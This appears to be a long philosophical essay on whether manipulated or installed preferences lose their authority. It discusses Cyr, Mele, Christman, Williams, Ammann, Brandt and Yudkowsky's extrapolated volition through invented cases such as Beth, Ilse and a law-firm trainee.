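1. People whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do.
2. There is no relevant difference between these people and people who act from a character that a manipulator gave them, as Beth does.
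3. Therefore people like Beth can be responsible for what they do, and historicism is false.

The reason to accept premise 1 is that anyone who is responsible for their actions must have a first action for which they are responsible. Suppose that little Tony, at seven, keeps a toy he knows belongs to a friend, and that this is his first such action. His character came from his genes, his parents and things he did when he was too young to be responsible for them. If that were enough to excuse him, it would also excuse whatever he did next, and he could never become responsible for anything.

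The most serious objection to premise 1 is that nobody ever begins to be responsible. Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that to be truly responsible for what you do, you would have to be responsible for the way you are. But you could only be responsible for that if you had chosen it, and your choice would have depended on the way you already were. Cyr replies that we must accept premise 1 to avoid this scepticism. That is a good answer to historicists, who also believe that people are responsible for some of what they do, but it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind.

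In 2020, Marcela Herdova raised a related doubt about Cyr's claim that people gradually gain control over their characters. She argues that a major change in values is what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. A person can't choose such a change for the reasons that would justify it, because they can't appreciate those reasons until they have changed. Cyr replies that smaller changes are enough. Someone who decides every few months to be a little more patient could end up with a character that is partly their own work. This is plausible, but it leaves open how many of their small changes most people chose.

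In *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) and a later paper, Mele disputes premise 2. He argues that ordinary children have some control over their values even before they are responsible for anything. Little Tony could notice that other children avoided him when he grabbed their toys, and behave differently the next day. But Beth had no control over what the brainwashers did.

In response, Cyr imagines little Anton, who is exactly like Tony except that someone has just manipulated him into having Tony's values. On Mele's view, Tony is responsible for keeping the toy but Anton is not. Cyr finds this implausible, because neither boy is responsible for having the values he acts on. Cyr expects historicists to disagree about the example, so he also argues that his view explains more.

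Mele agrees that Beth can eventually become responsible for acting on her new values. In his longer version of the story, the brainwashers leave whatever Beth values most untouched, and a year later she has embraced the new values because she sees them as supporting it. Cyr asks why she couldn't have embraced them on the first morning. Mele mentions that Beth benefits from a year's experience, which seems a better answer than Cyr allows, since by then she knows what twelve-hour days are like. But she would have learned that gradually, which fits better with Cyr's view that responsibility returns gradually than with the view that it returns all at once. So Cyr's view seems the most convincing of the three, as long as people are responsible for anything.

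Beth and little Tony also differ in a way that matters more outside the debate about responsibility. Beth had spent years refining her values before the dean destroyed them, whereas Tony had no comparable set of values for his upbringing to destroy.

### From responsibility to satisfying a preference

Philosophers devised most of these cases to work out when people deserve praise or blame for their actions, which is a different question from whether anyone should satisfy a preference. A toddler isn't responsible for liking strawberries, but that is no reason to give her something else. If Ilse's wish to dominate the neighbouring country is thoroughly her own, she is more to blame for acting on it, but the neighbours have just as much reason to object. Endorsement can make a preference more truly someone's own without giving anyone else a reason to help fulfil it.

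Suppose a new dean learns what happened to Beth and has to decide whether to offer her a research post with long hours or a four-day week. Beth now prefers the research post. Talbert's argument doesn't help the dean, because it is about when other people may resent Beth. Even if she deserves full credit for reviewing the manuscript, her old self had considered this way of life and rejected it. Fischer's suggestion is more useful. If people notice a lack of autonomy in Beth, that lack could be a reason to give less weight to her new preference, whether or not it affects her responsibility.

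The objection about installed approval applies fully to the new dean's decision. Approval is useful evidence that a life suits someone only if they would probably have withheld it had the life been wrong for them. Suppose long hours would suit half of all philosophers. If the brainwashers transformed 100 philosophers and asked whether they liked their new lives, all 100 would say yes, so the chance that the life suits any one of them would still be 50 percent. Now suppose 100 other philosophers try long hours for a year and are free to stop. Perhaps 45 of the 50 whom the life suits would say yes, along with 10 of the other 50, so a yes from one of these philosophers would mean about an 82 percent chance that the life suits them.

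Premise 1 of Cyr's argument also applies here. An unchosen cause can't be enough to discount a preference. Ann may love philosophy only because she had a brilliant teacher at sixteen, and having that teacher was as much a matter of luck for her as the dean's plan was for Beth.

Cyr's idea of degrees is also attractive here, since the new dean could give Beth's preference some weight now and more after she has lived with it for a few years. But Cyr is discussing degrees of responsibility, which he bases on control. Discounting a preference because its holder had little control over it needs a further argument, since people also have little control over liking strawberries, and we don't discount that preference.

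### How workplaces differ from the dean's brainwashing

Derk Pereboom, who doubts that people are responsible for their actions if earlier causes determine them, describes four cases that can make ordinary socialization look like a slow kind of brainwashing. In each, a Professor Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists make his reasoning selfish by pressing a button. In the second, they have programmed him in advance. In the third, he becomes just as selfish by growing up in an egoistic society, and in the fourth he has an ordinary life. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't in the last.

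McKenna answers by starting from the ordinary case. An open-minded person wouldn't be sure that Plum lacks responsibility there, so by the same steps they shouldn't be sure that he lacks it in the button case either. Whether Pereboom or McKenna is right, Pereboom's series is about causes that fully determine what Plum does. It doesn't show that a promotion ladder affects people the way brainwashing affects Beth.

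The most obvious difference is that workplaces change people gradually. A trainee who stays until seven in her first month and until nine by her third year has had hundreds of evenings to ask herself whether she likes living this way. She can also see much of what the firm is doing, whereas Beth doesn't know that anyone has done anything to her. The trainee attended the induction course, knows how promotions work, and has probably heard her colleagues make fun of the company's slogans.

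An employee can also resist. Mike, the steelworker whom Akerlof and Kranton describe, took his employer's wages for years without adopting its values. He could do this because he still cared about other things, whereas the brainwashers removed every value that could have given Beth a reason to object. This makes most workplace influence look more like the subliminal message that gave Carl an extra urge to snack. John Christman's test is whether a person would have resisted the process if they had attended to it, and this is also easier to apply to the trainee than to Beth.

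But a single urge is not much like a decade of appraisals and promotions. Gradual change can be harder to notice than sudden change. Sally woke up surprised by her new desire because she remembered what she used to be like, but the trainee may never be surprised by how she has changed. Long hours can also weaken the trainee's other values without anyone intending it, as friends stop inviting her out and she gives up the piano. Her freedom to resist depends on her circumstances, since someone with savings can leave a firm more easily than someone whose visa depends on the job.

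Even so, the trainee probably keeps some of the values she arrived with. If she wonders how the firm has changed her, she can call a friend who left after the first year, and may recognize what the friend misses about their old life. Beth could call her old friends too, but she would judge what they told her by Ann's values.

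## When the origin of a preference counts against it

Most people would say that the dean's brainwashing counts against Beth's new preference for long hours, and that a firm's promotion ladder counts much less against its trainee's. To defend that judgement, we need a test that rules out some origins without ruling out every preference that another person caused. Philosophers have proposed several tests, and disagree about whether to look at how the person would react to the preference's history, whose power produced it, or how much control the person had while it was forming.

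### Learning how a preference arose

John Christman relies on the person's own reaction. He first set out his test in 1991 as three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
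2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Suppose a boy fights against the piano lessons his mother makes him take, but at forty he plays every evening. He resisted the process that produced his love of the piano, so he seems to fail the first condition, yet it would be odd to say that this love isn't his own. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead how a person would respond now if she reflected on a desire in light of how it actually arose. Richard Brandt's better-known test confronts her with facts about what she wants. For Christman, the desire is autonomous only if this reflection would not alienate her from it. To be alienated, and not just embarrassed, she would have to both feel and judge that she can't keep the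 desire as part of an acceptable story of her life, which is clearly not true of the pianist.

Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that an account of this kind appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. But the reflection is hypothetical, so other people can supply some of the missing knowledge. A historian with the ministry's files could tell Ilse much more about her schooling than she could work out alone.

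Installed approval is as much a problem for this test as for Frankfurt's and Watson's. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that a person's present psychology determines how she would react to her history, so Christman's later test will have trouble distinguishing between people who now think alike, such as Ann and Beth. Christman can reply that Ann would be reacting to a story about a gifted teacher and Beth to one about a team of brainwashers, which may well horrify her. But Beth's reaction depends on the values she has now. If she now thinks that nothing matters as much as good philosophy, she may be grateful to the dean, and a careful dean would have made sure that she would be.

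Christman also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, so he could say that Beth's new values distort hers. But as Weimer points out, a manipulator can leave his victim's ability to reflect intact and change only the values she reflects with. Ann's love of philosophy would also be a distortion if every value that people reflect with is one. If only installed values are distortions, we need some other reason to think that installing them was wrong, and the test was meant to give us that reason.

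The test can also go wrong in the opposite direction. A habitually self-critical man might feel alienated from almost any desire he examined, including the ones nobody gave him. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that all theories based on endorsement or the absence of alienation have difficulty with certain people whose alienation is authentic.

One way to avoid both mistakes is to set the person's feelings aside. *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* distinguishes subjective alienation, which depends on a person's attitudes, from objective alienation, which exists whether or not she notices it. Someone who fails to develop her talents may be objectively alienated from herself while feeling fine. Beth could then be alienated from her new life even though she loves it. But somebody else would have to decide what Beth is really like, and Christman's approach is attractive largely because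 it leaves that to her.

The test seems more useful when a person recoils than when she doesn't. If Beth is horrified to learn what the dean did, even though he chose the values she now judges by, that is strong evidence against her new preference. We learn very little if she isn't bothered, since those values may be the reason.

### Approval that power produced

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Bernard Williams starts from the claim that the power to coerce people can't by itself justify using it. A state that claims authority over people, and tells them that they would be wrong to fight back, therefore owes each of them a justification. Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. A state therefore can't meet its obligation by drilling people until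 they agree.

Suppose a regime closes the independent newspapers, rewrites the schoolbooks, and twenty years later wins a referendum on its rule with 90 percent of the vote. Under this principle, the regime can't cite the result as proof of its right to govern. Williams thinks the principle applies easily when people at the bottom of a racial or sexual hierarchy accept the stories that justify it. He admits that in other cases it is hard to decide what coercive power has "produced". A state influences its citizens' loyalties even when it isn't trying to, for example by fixing the borders within which they feel at home.

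In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams turned the principle into the question of whether a group would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. He saw that the answer depends on what else they believe. Almost every belief will survive if they keep the rest of their present outlook, while a completely foreign outlook will determine the answer by itself, so that the question about origins adds nothing.

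Williams therefore imagines people at the bottom of a hierarchy criticising their own beliefs step by step. They start out believing that the hierarchy is just. They then notice that they believe this only because people higher up taught them to. Next they notice that the hierarchy gives these teachers their authority, so the teachers are in a position to vouch for it only if it really is just. Finally, they see why people who benefit from the hierarchy would believe in it and teach it even if it were unjust.

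Pupils also learn mathematics from people with power over them, often unwillingly. But nobody has an obvious reason to teach false arithmetic, and the lessons themselves show pupils how to check the answers. Williams puts no numbers on this difference, but we can. Let $J$ be the claim that a lesson is true and $T$ the fact that teachers teach it. Then

$$\frac{P(J\mid T)}{P(\text{not }J\mid T)}=\frac{P(J)}{P(\text{not }J)}\times\frac{P(T\mid J)}{P(T\mid \text{not }J)}.$$

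Suppose a pupil is undecided about which of two rivers is longer, and her geography teacher would name a river with probability 0.95 if it is the longer one and 0.05 if it isn't. Hearing the teacher name a river should raise her confidence that it is the longer one from 50 to 95 percent. Now suppose a ministry would teach that the nation deserves to rule its neighbours with probability 0.9 whether or not that is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the lesson should not change her confidence in the claim.

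Williams thinks the people at the bottom of the hierarchy should end up rejecting it, not just doubting it. They already knew that others had power over them and were better off, and without the justification they have no reason to accept this. Similarly, nobody should support a war without a justification. If the ministry's lessons were Ilse's only reason to think her country should rule its neighbour, she should stop wanting it to, even if nobody has shown her the lessons were false.

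Raymond Geuss examined a stricter test in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a study of Jürgen Habermas and the Frankfurt School of social critics. According to *Ideal Speech*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, Geuss found three ways in Habermas of freeing people from an ideology. Critics can show them that their beliefs don't match the world, have origins they would not accept on reflection, or have consequences they would disavow. Geuss's summary, quoted in a reader's review on LibraryThing's *Raymond Geuss* page, is that an outlook is unacceptable on reflection if people could *only* have acquired it under coercion.

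Jingoism would probably pass this stricter test, because the audiences of 1878 bought tickets to sing about fighting the Russians. Ilse, however, acquired hers in a compulsory history course. Williams's question is more useful here because it is about how particular people came to believe something, not whether anybody could have come to believe it freely.

However, the critical theory principle concerns only whether people's acceptance can justify the power that produced it. Suppose the regime also taught its citizens to love folk music. Since nobody cites that taste as proof of the regime's right to rule, the principle gives us no reason to deny them the music.

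### Directing the change and being able to stop it

Ammann judges a value change by the process that produced it rather than by whether the new value is good, because a person's earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the change was an improvement, and it is unclear which of them should decide. Political philosophers do the same when they call an institution legitimate because of its procedures. Ammann considers a change more legitimate the more the person determined it for herself and the more she could slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

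She illustrates this with three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert, but he suspects that his friend, who adores jazz, hears something in it that he can't. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he loves it too. Nobody makes him do this, and he could give up at any point. His weeks of listening are an example of what Agnes Callard calls aspiration.

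Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs, to make its members love the music. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods soon undermine her ability to direct what is happening to her. Since she and Daniel end up with the same harmless value, the objection to her case has to be about how she acquired it.

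Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos praising it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Unlike Daniel, Finley wasn't looking for anything. The company's financial interests arguably shape the system more than any wish to broaden Finley's horizons, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But Finley could have closed the app much more easily than Elsa could have left the cult. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She admits that self-determination alone doesn't settle everything, and wants to test the idea on parenting and education, where the person changing is often too young to direct much of the change.

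A reader suggested that some changes could be acceptable even if nobody could stop them halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. The person might approve both before and after the change, and so might a better-informed version of them. Ammann saw the appeal, since people can benefit from committing themselves for a while. But she doubted that there is always a single better-informed self to consult, and pointed out that we don't know what such a self would accept.

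A person can also direct a change in herself and then be unable to reverse it. In a case that Weimer develops from Mele, an addiction specialist deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study its effects. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving. Although she completely directed the craving's development, it seems wrong to say that she governs herself in having it now.

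Objecting to every preference that a person can't get rid of would be too strict, though. Martin Luther supposedly told the Diet of Worms that he could "do no other", and his convictions seem to have been his own. For Weimer, the important question is whether Luther could have responded to good evidence against them. He imagines someone showing Luther, the night before he spoke, that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages on which Luther's reforms depended. If Luther had been unable to take this in, or to revise his views after accepting it, we might start to doubt that he controlled his convictions.

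Weimer adds a second addict, who has the willpower to quit but thinks so constantly about her next dose that she never considers whether to. He concludes that people keep a value autonomously only if they are able and disposed to recognize when they ought to give it up, and able to act on that judgement. This is a helpful addition to Ammann's test, because nobody can control what shaped their values at the age of nine, but an adult may or may not be able to reconsider those values.

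### Whether it is a fallacy to judge a value by its origin

Many philosophers call it a *genetic fallacy* to reject an idea because of where it came from. A bigot, for example, may tell you the correct time. Williams agreed that a belief isn't discredited just because someone caused it, even if they used power to do so. He described much good education as "a benign form of seduction".

An example of Richard Joyce's, retold in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), shows how an origin can still matter. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you have no justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call such a discovery an *undercutting defeater*, meaning that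 it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite one.

So if a ministry taught people to want national greatness, it doesn't follow that national greatness is worthless. But a person who notices that the lessons gave her no reason to want it can still ask whether she has a reason from elsewhere.

This reply works for values as well as beliefs, because people who value something think it is good. It doesn't work for tastes. If the pill had made you like mangoes, you would have no reason to stop eating them. Ambition may be partly a value and partly a taste. If an employee learns that her firm had selfish reasons for telling her that success makes a life worthwhile, she should look for a better reason to believe it. But if she just enjoys winning contracts, she doesn't have to justify that.

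### Values that come from parents and evolution

Evolutionary debunking arguments seem to treat an unchosen cause as counting against everyone's values. Dale and Saad explain that these arguments combine the causal claim that natural selection did much to shape our values with the claim that it doesn't track moral truth. The conclusion is that those values are unjustified.

Some of these arguments are local. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. François Jaquet makes a similar argument against values that favour our own species. Others are global. Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so the values they passed on to us are extremely unlikely to match those truths.

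Dale and Saad consider the global arguments the most threatening but probably the least plausible. When an argument would make us discard a huge share of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Some philosophers also think that debunking arguments would discredit other kinds of belief. A person who accepted the most ambitious version could not trust any value, including the ones she would need to decide what to do next. Dale and Saad point out that an engineer who accepted it would have no values to align an AI with.

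A local argument must show how the preference it targets differs from others. Jingoism taught by a ministry with an interest in war can meet this test, because the ministry would have taught its pupils to despise the neighbours whether or not the neighbours deserved it, and it discouraged the pupils from finding out. A child who learns not to hit people by seeing her brother cry didn't choose that experience either, but she can see for herself what is wrong with hitting.

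Street's own solution is that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, roughly as the rules of etiquette do. The merely historical origin of the rules for holding a fork doesn't count against them, since there is nothing else for them to match. This view protects our evolved values from the objection about their origin, but it could equally protect the jingoist's. If a state has changed enough people's attitudes, and morality is whatever follows from those attitudes, the state may have changed what is right. Street holds that moral truths are the ones a certain procedure would construct from people's attitudes, so whether her view protects the jingoist's values depends largely on whether that procedure would remove attitudes like Ilse's.

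Williams offered another test for which histories should worry us. He thought that history vindicates a change of outlook if people with the old outlook and people with the new one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. Einstein's physics passes because it explains why Newton's worked so well in familiar cases. Williams thought liberalism fails because supporters of the old European monarchies did not share an aim that liberal ideas served better, so the liberals did not win by argument.

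In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan objects that Williams applied this standard unevenly, comparing modern physics only with its close ancestors but liberalism with every rival it has ever had. If we compare near neighbours in both cases, some moral changes meet the standard too. Srinivasan's example is the change from a liberalism that supported empire to one that opposed it.

That example suggests how to treat particular people without condemning everyone's values. A liberal who cheered for the Boer War because he thought it would bring freedom to South Africa could later turn against it by asking how much freedom it had brought, and his earlier self would understand the question. Ilse would probably find it much harder to justify her view to the eight-year-old she was before the history course. She could say that the neighbours are inferior, but the girl played with their children and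 would have no reason to believe it.

### Good values from powerful teachers

If teaching values out of self-interest discredits them, it seems to discredit some excellent ones. After 1945, West German schools taught pupils to condemn antisemitism, and the governments that ran those schools badly needed to regain their neighbours' trust. The pupils were as young as Ilse was and had no more say in the curriculum than she did.

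But they could check what they had learned. Anyone who suspected that the lessons served the government could visit the camps, read the trial records, or talk to survivors. So a pupil who properly understood why her school taught her to condemn antisemitism would have little reason to stop condemning it. Williams's question leads to a sensible answer here, because it lets people keep a value if they find good reasons for it elsewhere. The powerful often teach true and useful things for their own convenience. Schools, for example, may insist on honesty partly because it makes exams easier to run.

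Ammann's test is stricter. She writes that it would forbid anyone from pressing a button that magically turned the whole world against war, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone. She accepts that her test will sometimes rule out good changes like this one, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy altogether would be much worse.

She is probably right about the button, because someone who would press it for peace has no principled objection to others pressing buttons for their own causes. But it doesn't follow that people should lose good values that an illegitimate process has already given them. If somebody had pressed the button last year, a former jingoist might now have excellent reasons to prefer peace, and he could keep them while condemning what was done to him. An illegitimate process wrongs the person who undergoes it, which is a reason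 to prevent the process but not always a reason to undo the result.

### Causes that serve nobody's ends

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences like the fox's *adaptive*. They adjust to what a person can get, through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to be content with less.

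Suppose no woman in a remote village has ever had a paid job, because the nearest employer is forty miles away and there is no bus. The women say they have never wanted a job. Then a cannery opens nearby and half of them apply. Nobody installed their earlier contentment, but it was poor evidence of what would suit them. So an impersonal cause can give us as much reason as a selfish one to doubt a preference.

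Several philosophers who study ideology also put little weight on anybody's intentions. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology*, suggests calling attitudes ideological to the degree that they come from society and help to sustain it. Sally Haslanger calls a set of shared cultural meanings ideological if it functions to create or sustain injustice. By her standard, an ideal of the tireless professional could be ideological even if it arose by accident. Its role in injustice may be a good reason to oppose the ideal, but that objection concerns what the ideal does, and would apply equally if everyone had adopted it after careful thought.

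Gideon Yaffe gives a reason to worry more about a preference when other people caused it. In *Indoctrination, Coercion and Freedom of Will* (2003), he defines indoctrination as causing someone to respond to reasons in a pattern that serves the indoctrinator's ends. Manipulators monitor whether their victims comply and step in if something threatens to lead them off course, which neutral causes don't do. If a recession leaves an accountant with only night work and he comes to like it, a friend can still tempt him back to ordinary hours. If his manager needs night staff and has been encouraging the preference, she may notice him wavering and offer him a bonus or a new title to keep him on nights. Yaffe thinks this makes the accountant less free, because part of what people want from freedom is for very different ways of life to remain open to them.

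Yaffe's argument is convincing while the manipulator is still watching. Once Ilse's government has fallen, nobody is steering her, so by Yaffe's reasoning her wish should worry us less than it did. The watcher doesn't have to be selfish, either. A devoted mother who steers her son back to medicine every time he mentions the theatre closes off his alternatives as effectively as a manager would.

It therefore seems better to treat an actor's selfish motive as a warning than as a defect in the preference itself. An actor who gains from a value is more likely to be still protecting it, and more likely to be one who would have taught it whatever its merits. Both are good reasons to investigate. But if a person turns out to have sound reasons of her own for the value and is free to give it up, the actor's selfishness alone is not a reason to discount it.

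### A jingoist and an ambitious trainee

Suppose that the ministry's history course did make Ilse want to dominate the neighbouring country, and that a firm's promotion ladder made its trainee want promotion for more than the money and the work. The table shows whether the origin of each preference counts against it under each test.

| Test | Ilse's wish for domination | The trainee's wish for promotion |
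|---|---|---|
| Christman: would she feel alienated on learning how it arose? | Probably not, but her calm is weak evidence | Probably not, since she knows most of the story |
| Williams: did power produce acceptance of itself? | Yes, if the government cites her support to justify its war | Mostly no, unless she has little freedom to leave |
| Ammann: did she direct the change, and could she stop or reverse it? | No, so the origin counts heavily against it | Partly, so the origin counts somewhat against it |

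If Ilse were horrified to read the ministry's plan, that would count strongly against her wish. But she is proud of it, and the same course probably taught her that a good school makes patriots of its pupils, so she may well think the ministry did its duty. Christman's 1991 version gives a less certain answer. A nine-year-old who trusts her teacher won't resist the lesson, and it is unclear whether her age counts as inhibiting self-reflection. If it does, almost everything she learned at that age is open to the same objection.

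The trainee saw much of what the firm was doing, so little in a full account of how her ambition formed would surprise her. But if she found a memo in which the partners agreed to keep holding out promotions they did not intend to grant, she might no longer be able to see her late nights as part of a life she accepts.

Under Williams's principle, the government can't use Ilse's support to justify a war if its own compulsory schooling produced that support. The principle doesn't imply that she should lose her vote or that her other wishes matter less. His question about beliefs goes further, because if she properly understood the course, she would see that the ministry had reason to teach her contempt for the neighbours whatever they were like. She could still keep her wish if she had other reasons for it, but her grandfather's war stories are unlikely to give her good ones.

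The trainee's firm can dismiss her but not imprison her, and it doesn't usually need her ambition to justify its right to employ her. She can also check what it has taught her by looking at whether the people two grades above her seem to be living well. The principle has more force if the firm defends seventy-hour weeks by saying that its staff love them, and more still if the trainee isn't free to leave.

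Ilse's contempt for people from the neighbouring country does worst on Ammann's test, because she had to attend the course, was too young to direct what it did to her, and had no other account to compare it with. In those respects she was closer to Elsa than to Finley, though nobody drugged her. If she meets people from that country as an adult and is able to reconsider her contempt, she has at least some of the control that Weimer requires.

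The trainee is more like Finley. She chose the firm and could have left, but she didn't set out to become someone who cares this much about promotion, and the people who designed the promotion system profit from the change. The case against her preference would be stronger if she lost the ability to reconsider it. If a doctor told her that her hours were damaging her heart and she spent the appointment thinking about her next appraisal, she would be in much the same position as the addict who could quit but never asks herself whether she should.

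## What extrapolation does to an installed preference

Judging a preference by its origin requires knowing that origin, and the evidence is often missing. Extrapolation could avoid the need to find it, because it subjects all of a person's preferences to the same facts and reflection, whoever caused them.

Moral philosophers proposed versions of this long before anyone wanted to build it into a machine. Velleman (1988) notes that Richard Brandt's version closely resembles earlier ones by Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is a good place to start because he explains in detail how facts could change what people want.

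### Brandt's test

Brandt tests a desire by having the person repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when it can affect the desire. He called this process *cognitive psychotherapy*. A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational otherwise. The test applies even to things people want for their own sake, so it covers installed values as well as mistakes about means.

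Brandt used the psychology of learning to explain how facts could weaken a desire of that kind. Suppose a woman fears all dogs because one bit her when she was five. If she repeatedly pictures what dogs are actually like, nearly all the dogs she pictures will be harmless, and the fear should fade.

Her mistake was to generalise from an untypical case. Brandt thought people may also want something because of a false belief, or want it too much because they went without it as children. Most importantly for installed preferences, he thought people pick up many desires and aversions from parents, teachers and the surrounding culture, and that some of these are artificial, because experience of the thing itself could never have produced them. For example, a boy may learn to look down on manual work from the way his father talks about plumbers. If he pictured a plumber's working day often and accurately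 enough, he would find little in it to despise.

By this standard, many installed preferences would be irrational. But Brandt admitted that people learn some desires so firmly and so early that no amount of information would extinguish them, and that "by my definition these qualify as rational". This is awkward because parents and schools have the most influence in childhood. If a ministry taught children contempt for their neighbours, that contempt would count as rational as long as the teaching was effective enough that no information could undo it.

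Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects to how readily Brandt accepts this. Some people eat compulsively although they know the dangers, and some alcoholics go on drinking after losing their jobs, families and friends. On Brandt's account, their cravings count as rational if more information wouldn't change those cravings. Sennett also objects that Brandt gives no argument for dividing all desires into rational and irrational ones. He suggests three classes instead. Facts would weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and have no effect on *non-rational* ones.

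Ilse's wish to dominate the neighbouring country might well be non-rational in this sense. If learning every relevant fact would leave her wish unchanged, the facts don't support it either, and its survival means much less than the word "rational" suggests.

The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's idea of relevant information is circular, because it counts information as relevant to a desire only if it would affect that desire. On this view, if medical research on the liver doesn't weaken a drinker's wish for oblivion, it isn't relevant, and nobody can criticise him for ignoring it. In the same way, letters from bereaved families in the neighbouring country would be irrelevant to Ilse's wish if they didn't move her, though most people would say that her indifference was the problem.

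Brandt also barred the process from using anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in other people's values. This is sensible, but installers face no such restriction. The academy that taught Tomas to despise cautious men used promotion and mockery, and Brandt's process would have to undo the effect using only facts. Sennett points out that many real therapies combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, so it is uncertain how much the information does by itself.

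Brandt's test may also remove desires that have nothing wrong with them. In Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991), a man wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he kept vividly picturing where it came from. The facts would destroy his desire only because he is squeamish, and that doesn't seem to be a reason for him to eat something else. Hubin argues that we should ask whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not just whether it would. But applying that standard requires judging which reactions to the facts are appropriate, and Brandt was trying to avoid such judgements.

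Peter Railton's version, which Loeb (1995) quotes, handles the tripe example better. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want *himself* to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. A man who would lose his taste for tripe if he knew all about it could still want his uninformed self to enjoy eating it. This doesn't help much with Ilse, though. If she would still be proud of her country's dominance when fully informed, she would presumably want her less informed self to be proud of it too.

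Velleman criticises Brandt's reliance on vividness because the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how they are represented. Ilse might learn about the war from a table of casualties, from a film about one of her country's soldiers, or from a film about a family in the village he is shelling. All three could be accurate, and her wish might survive one and not another. If there is no single right way to inform her, there may be no answer to whether her wish would survive the facts.

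### Knowing more and thinking faster

Brandt imagines changing only what people know and how vividly they know it. Yudkowsky (2004) goes much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describing humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together.

Before Ilse learns the truth about the border raids, her private support for the war is seven points. Four of those points depend on the lie about the raids, and the other three depend on pride in her country's dominance.

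Ruth is a trainee at a law firm who gives up twenty hours of free time a week, hoping to become a partner. She gives up twelve of them because she thinks success will make her happy, and the other eight because she wants to outrank people. Suppose the ministry installed Ilse's pride and the firm installed Ruth's wish to outrank people.

Yudkowsky illustrates knowing more with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Ilse is similarly mistaken about the raids, and learning the truth removes four points of her support. If the partners at Ruth's firm are no happier than the lawyers who left, and she learns this, she will stop giving up the twelve hours. But Ilse's pride and Ruth's wish for rank aren't means to something else, so these corrections don't change them.

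If Ilse and Ruth knew more, they would also know what the ministry had planned and what the partners had written to each other about motivating trainees. Either might change her mind if she resented having been used, but whether she resented it would depend on her present values, as it does in Christman's test.

Thinking faster, which Yudkowsky says includes thinking more intelligently, could expose inconsistencies. Ilse says great nations ought to rule lesser ones. If she wouldn't accept being ruled by a neighbouring country that became greater than hers, she has to give up that principle. But she can keep her wish by admitting that she just wants *her* country to rule. Ruth may notice that each promotion puts her among people of the same rank, with others still above them, and lose some interest in rising. Or she may realise she could outrank everyone by moving to a smaller firm.

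So better thinking can help people pursue an installed preference more efficiently without making them give it up. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would prefer a simpler method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear, but they would still want the banana. Similarly, Ilse might conclude that her country could dominate its neighbour more cheaply by buying its ports than by shelling its villages. That would be much better for the villagers, but she would want domination as much as before.

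### Becoming better people, in company

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he tells himself it is to stop Steve hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He would still want to be free of hatred if he learned that celestial beings are a myth, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

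People's wish to be better could therefore remove preferences that facts and logic would not. Suppose Ilse's church tells her to love her enemies, and she wishes she were better at it. If she were more the person she wishes to be, she would take less pride in ruling them. Similarly, if Ruth is ashamed of the envy she feels when a colleague gets promoted, she would care less about rank if she were better by her own standards.

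But they might equally wish for the opposite. Ilse may admire her grandfather because he never doubted his country, and be ashamed when she pities the enemy. Ruth may worry that she isn't driven enough. Making them more like the people they wish to be would then make Ilse more jingoistic and Ruth more ambitious. Fred's case turns out well only because he already wants to stop hating.

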